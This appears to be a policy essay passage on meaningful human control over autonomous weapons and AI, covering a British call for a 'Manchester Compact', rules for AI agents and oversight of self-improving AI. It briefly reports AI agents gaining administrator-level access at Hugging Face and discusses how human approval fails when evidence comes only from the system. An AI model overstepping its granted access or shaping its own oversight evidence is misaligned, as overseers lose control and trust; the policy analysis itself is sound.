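The reasons for human review that do not depend on accuracy are also stronger for weapons. A commander can answer for an automatic weapon only if they can foresee roughly what it will do, which is easier for a gun that protects a ship from missiles than for a drone that searches a town for fighters. A soldier can decide not to shoot someone who is lawfully a target but is plainly trying to give up. Appeals and explanations after an attack do not help the victim. These reasons favour allowing automatic defence against missiles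 within a small area and for a short time, and requiring a person to decide on attacks against people.

Many governments and campaigners would call this "meaningful human control", a phrase that has wide support but, as Green notes, no agreed meaning. A definition would have to account for the Patriot missile system, whose operators had the power to stop the weapon but too little training and information to use that power well.

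### Britain's call for permanent control

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham was particularly worried about AI that improves itself without human direction. His call does not strictly contradict the law that had made automated decisions easier in Britain nine months earlier, because self-improving AI is a different matter from welfare claims. But a rule that humans must always keep control would have to cover both.

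A useful rule requiring human control would have to specify, for each kind of system, what a person must be able to change and how quickly. Requiring a person to approve each action would ban airbags, driverless taxis and the automatic shutdown of a dangerous AI agent, while almost every company already meets a requirement that somebody could eventually switch the system off. For an agent, a sensible time limit is how long it would need to do something irreversible. OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access at Hugging Face in about a day, so a weekly review would have been too infrequent to give people control.

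AI that helps to build its successor needs a different kind of limit, because no single action does the damage. People would have to approve each new stage of training or each increase in the system's access, and they would need enough time and independent evidence to refuse. Their approval would be a weak safeguard if the only evidence came from the system itself, or if refusing would harm the company so much that nobody dared to do it.

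The British regulator is already dealing with a smaller version of the problem. In October it asked for evidence on how organisations control AI agents that handle personal data, and it expects them to make a "deliberate" choice about how much autonomy an agent gets, according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026). It mentions limits on the tools an agent can use, a registered owner for each agent, and human approval for high-risk actions. An international agreement would need equally specific terms and some way for countries to check on one another.

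Inspectors would learn more by arriving unannounced, asking the staff on duty to halt a running system, and timing how long it took. Inspecting paperwork would be the cheapest check, but the recruitment managers had a click on file for every candidate they rejected, and a click doesn't show that anyone considered the decision.
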